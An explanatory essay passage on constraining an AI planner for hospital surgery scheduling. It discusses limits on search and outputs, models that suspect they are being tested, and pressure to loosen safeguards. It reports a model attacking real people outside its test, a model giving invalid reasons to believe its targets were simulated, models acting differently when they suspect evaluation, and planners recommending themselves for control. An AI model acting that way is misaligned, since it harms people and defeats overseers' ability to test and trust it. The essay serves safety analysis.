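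It therefore makes sense to treat the amount of search as a separate limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports this with a proof that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed score based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The theorem assumes an AI that knows its environment far better than a hospital's planner would, and it doesn't specify where to set the limit, so designers still have to find that by testing.

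### Planners that suspect a test

These tests rely on the planner producing the same kinds of plan in a test as in real use, and that assumption is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

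One difficulty is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits, while earlier models did so in 1% to 3%. More recently, Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that the suspicion had influenced a real choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit results.

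In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. They studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned test. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Good behavior is weaker evidence, because a model may behave differently once it believes the stakes are real.

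Limits on outputs have an advantage here because people can test them without the planner. The hospital's staff could write 200 harmful plans and count how many get past the checker. A checker with no step for the ten-day letter rejects it whatever the planner suspects. But this test covers only the hazards that staff can think of, so the surgeons should also keep reviewing a random share of the plans that the hospital uses.

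### Pressure to loosen the limits

A limit that passes every test can still fail because someone removes it. Dung and Mai point out that a higher safety tax, their broader version of Turner's alignment tax, gives people more reason to avoid it. Several protections can also fail together this way. A hospital that is 200 names short in November might use a single meeting to add a hiring step, extend plans to three months and lower the penalty weight.

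The writer Gwern expects such pressure to prevail in general. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise people, partly because people are slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, making the program faster can at most double the overall speed. In chess, humans working with programs at first chose the moves, but later mostly added mistakes. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to think will learn more efficiently. And an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as an advisor.

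A planner may also recommend putting itself in charge. *Tools want to become agents* observes that a planner looking for the most effective use of its owner's resources will find that it is one of the best of those resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic, because customers want it and it makes business sense.

The argument about speed is weaker for slow tasks. If the hospital's managers spend one day a month reviewing a plan that takes the other 29 days to carry out, skipping the review would speed up the work by about 3%. Even tasks that need speed don't require an unrestricted AI. Trading programs, for example, can act without waiting for a person and still be tightly restricted in which actions they may take.

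The argument about intelligence doesn't require unrestricted outputs either. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside the computation, such as which part of an input to examine or which examples to learn from. A planner can make all of these choices even if the only output it can submit is a month of theatre sessions built from 20 step types. Making them would strengthen its search, though, so the managers would have to repeat their tests. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

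These replies suggest that a limit is more likely to last if it interferes little with the task. The managers can measure this interference by removing one limit at a time in a test and recording the names gained and the patients harmed. If a limit keeps 150 names off the list and prevents no harm that the other limits wouldn't, they can drop it. They could require a new test before anyone loosens a remaining limit, and give the final decision to someone whose performance isn't measured by the length of the list.
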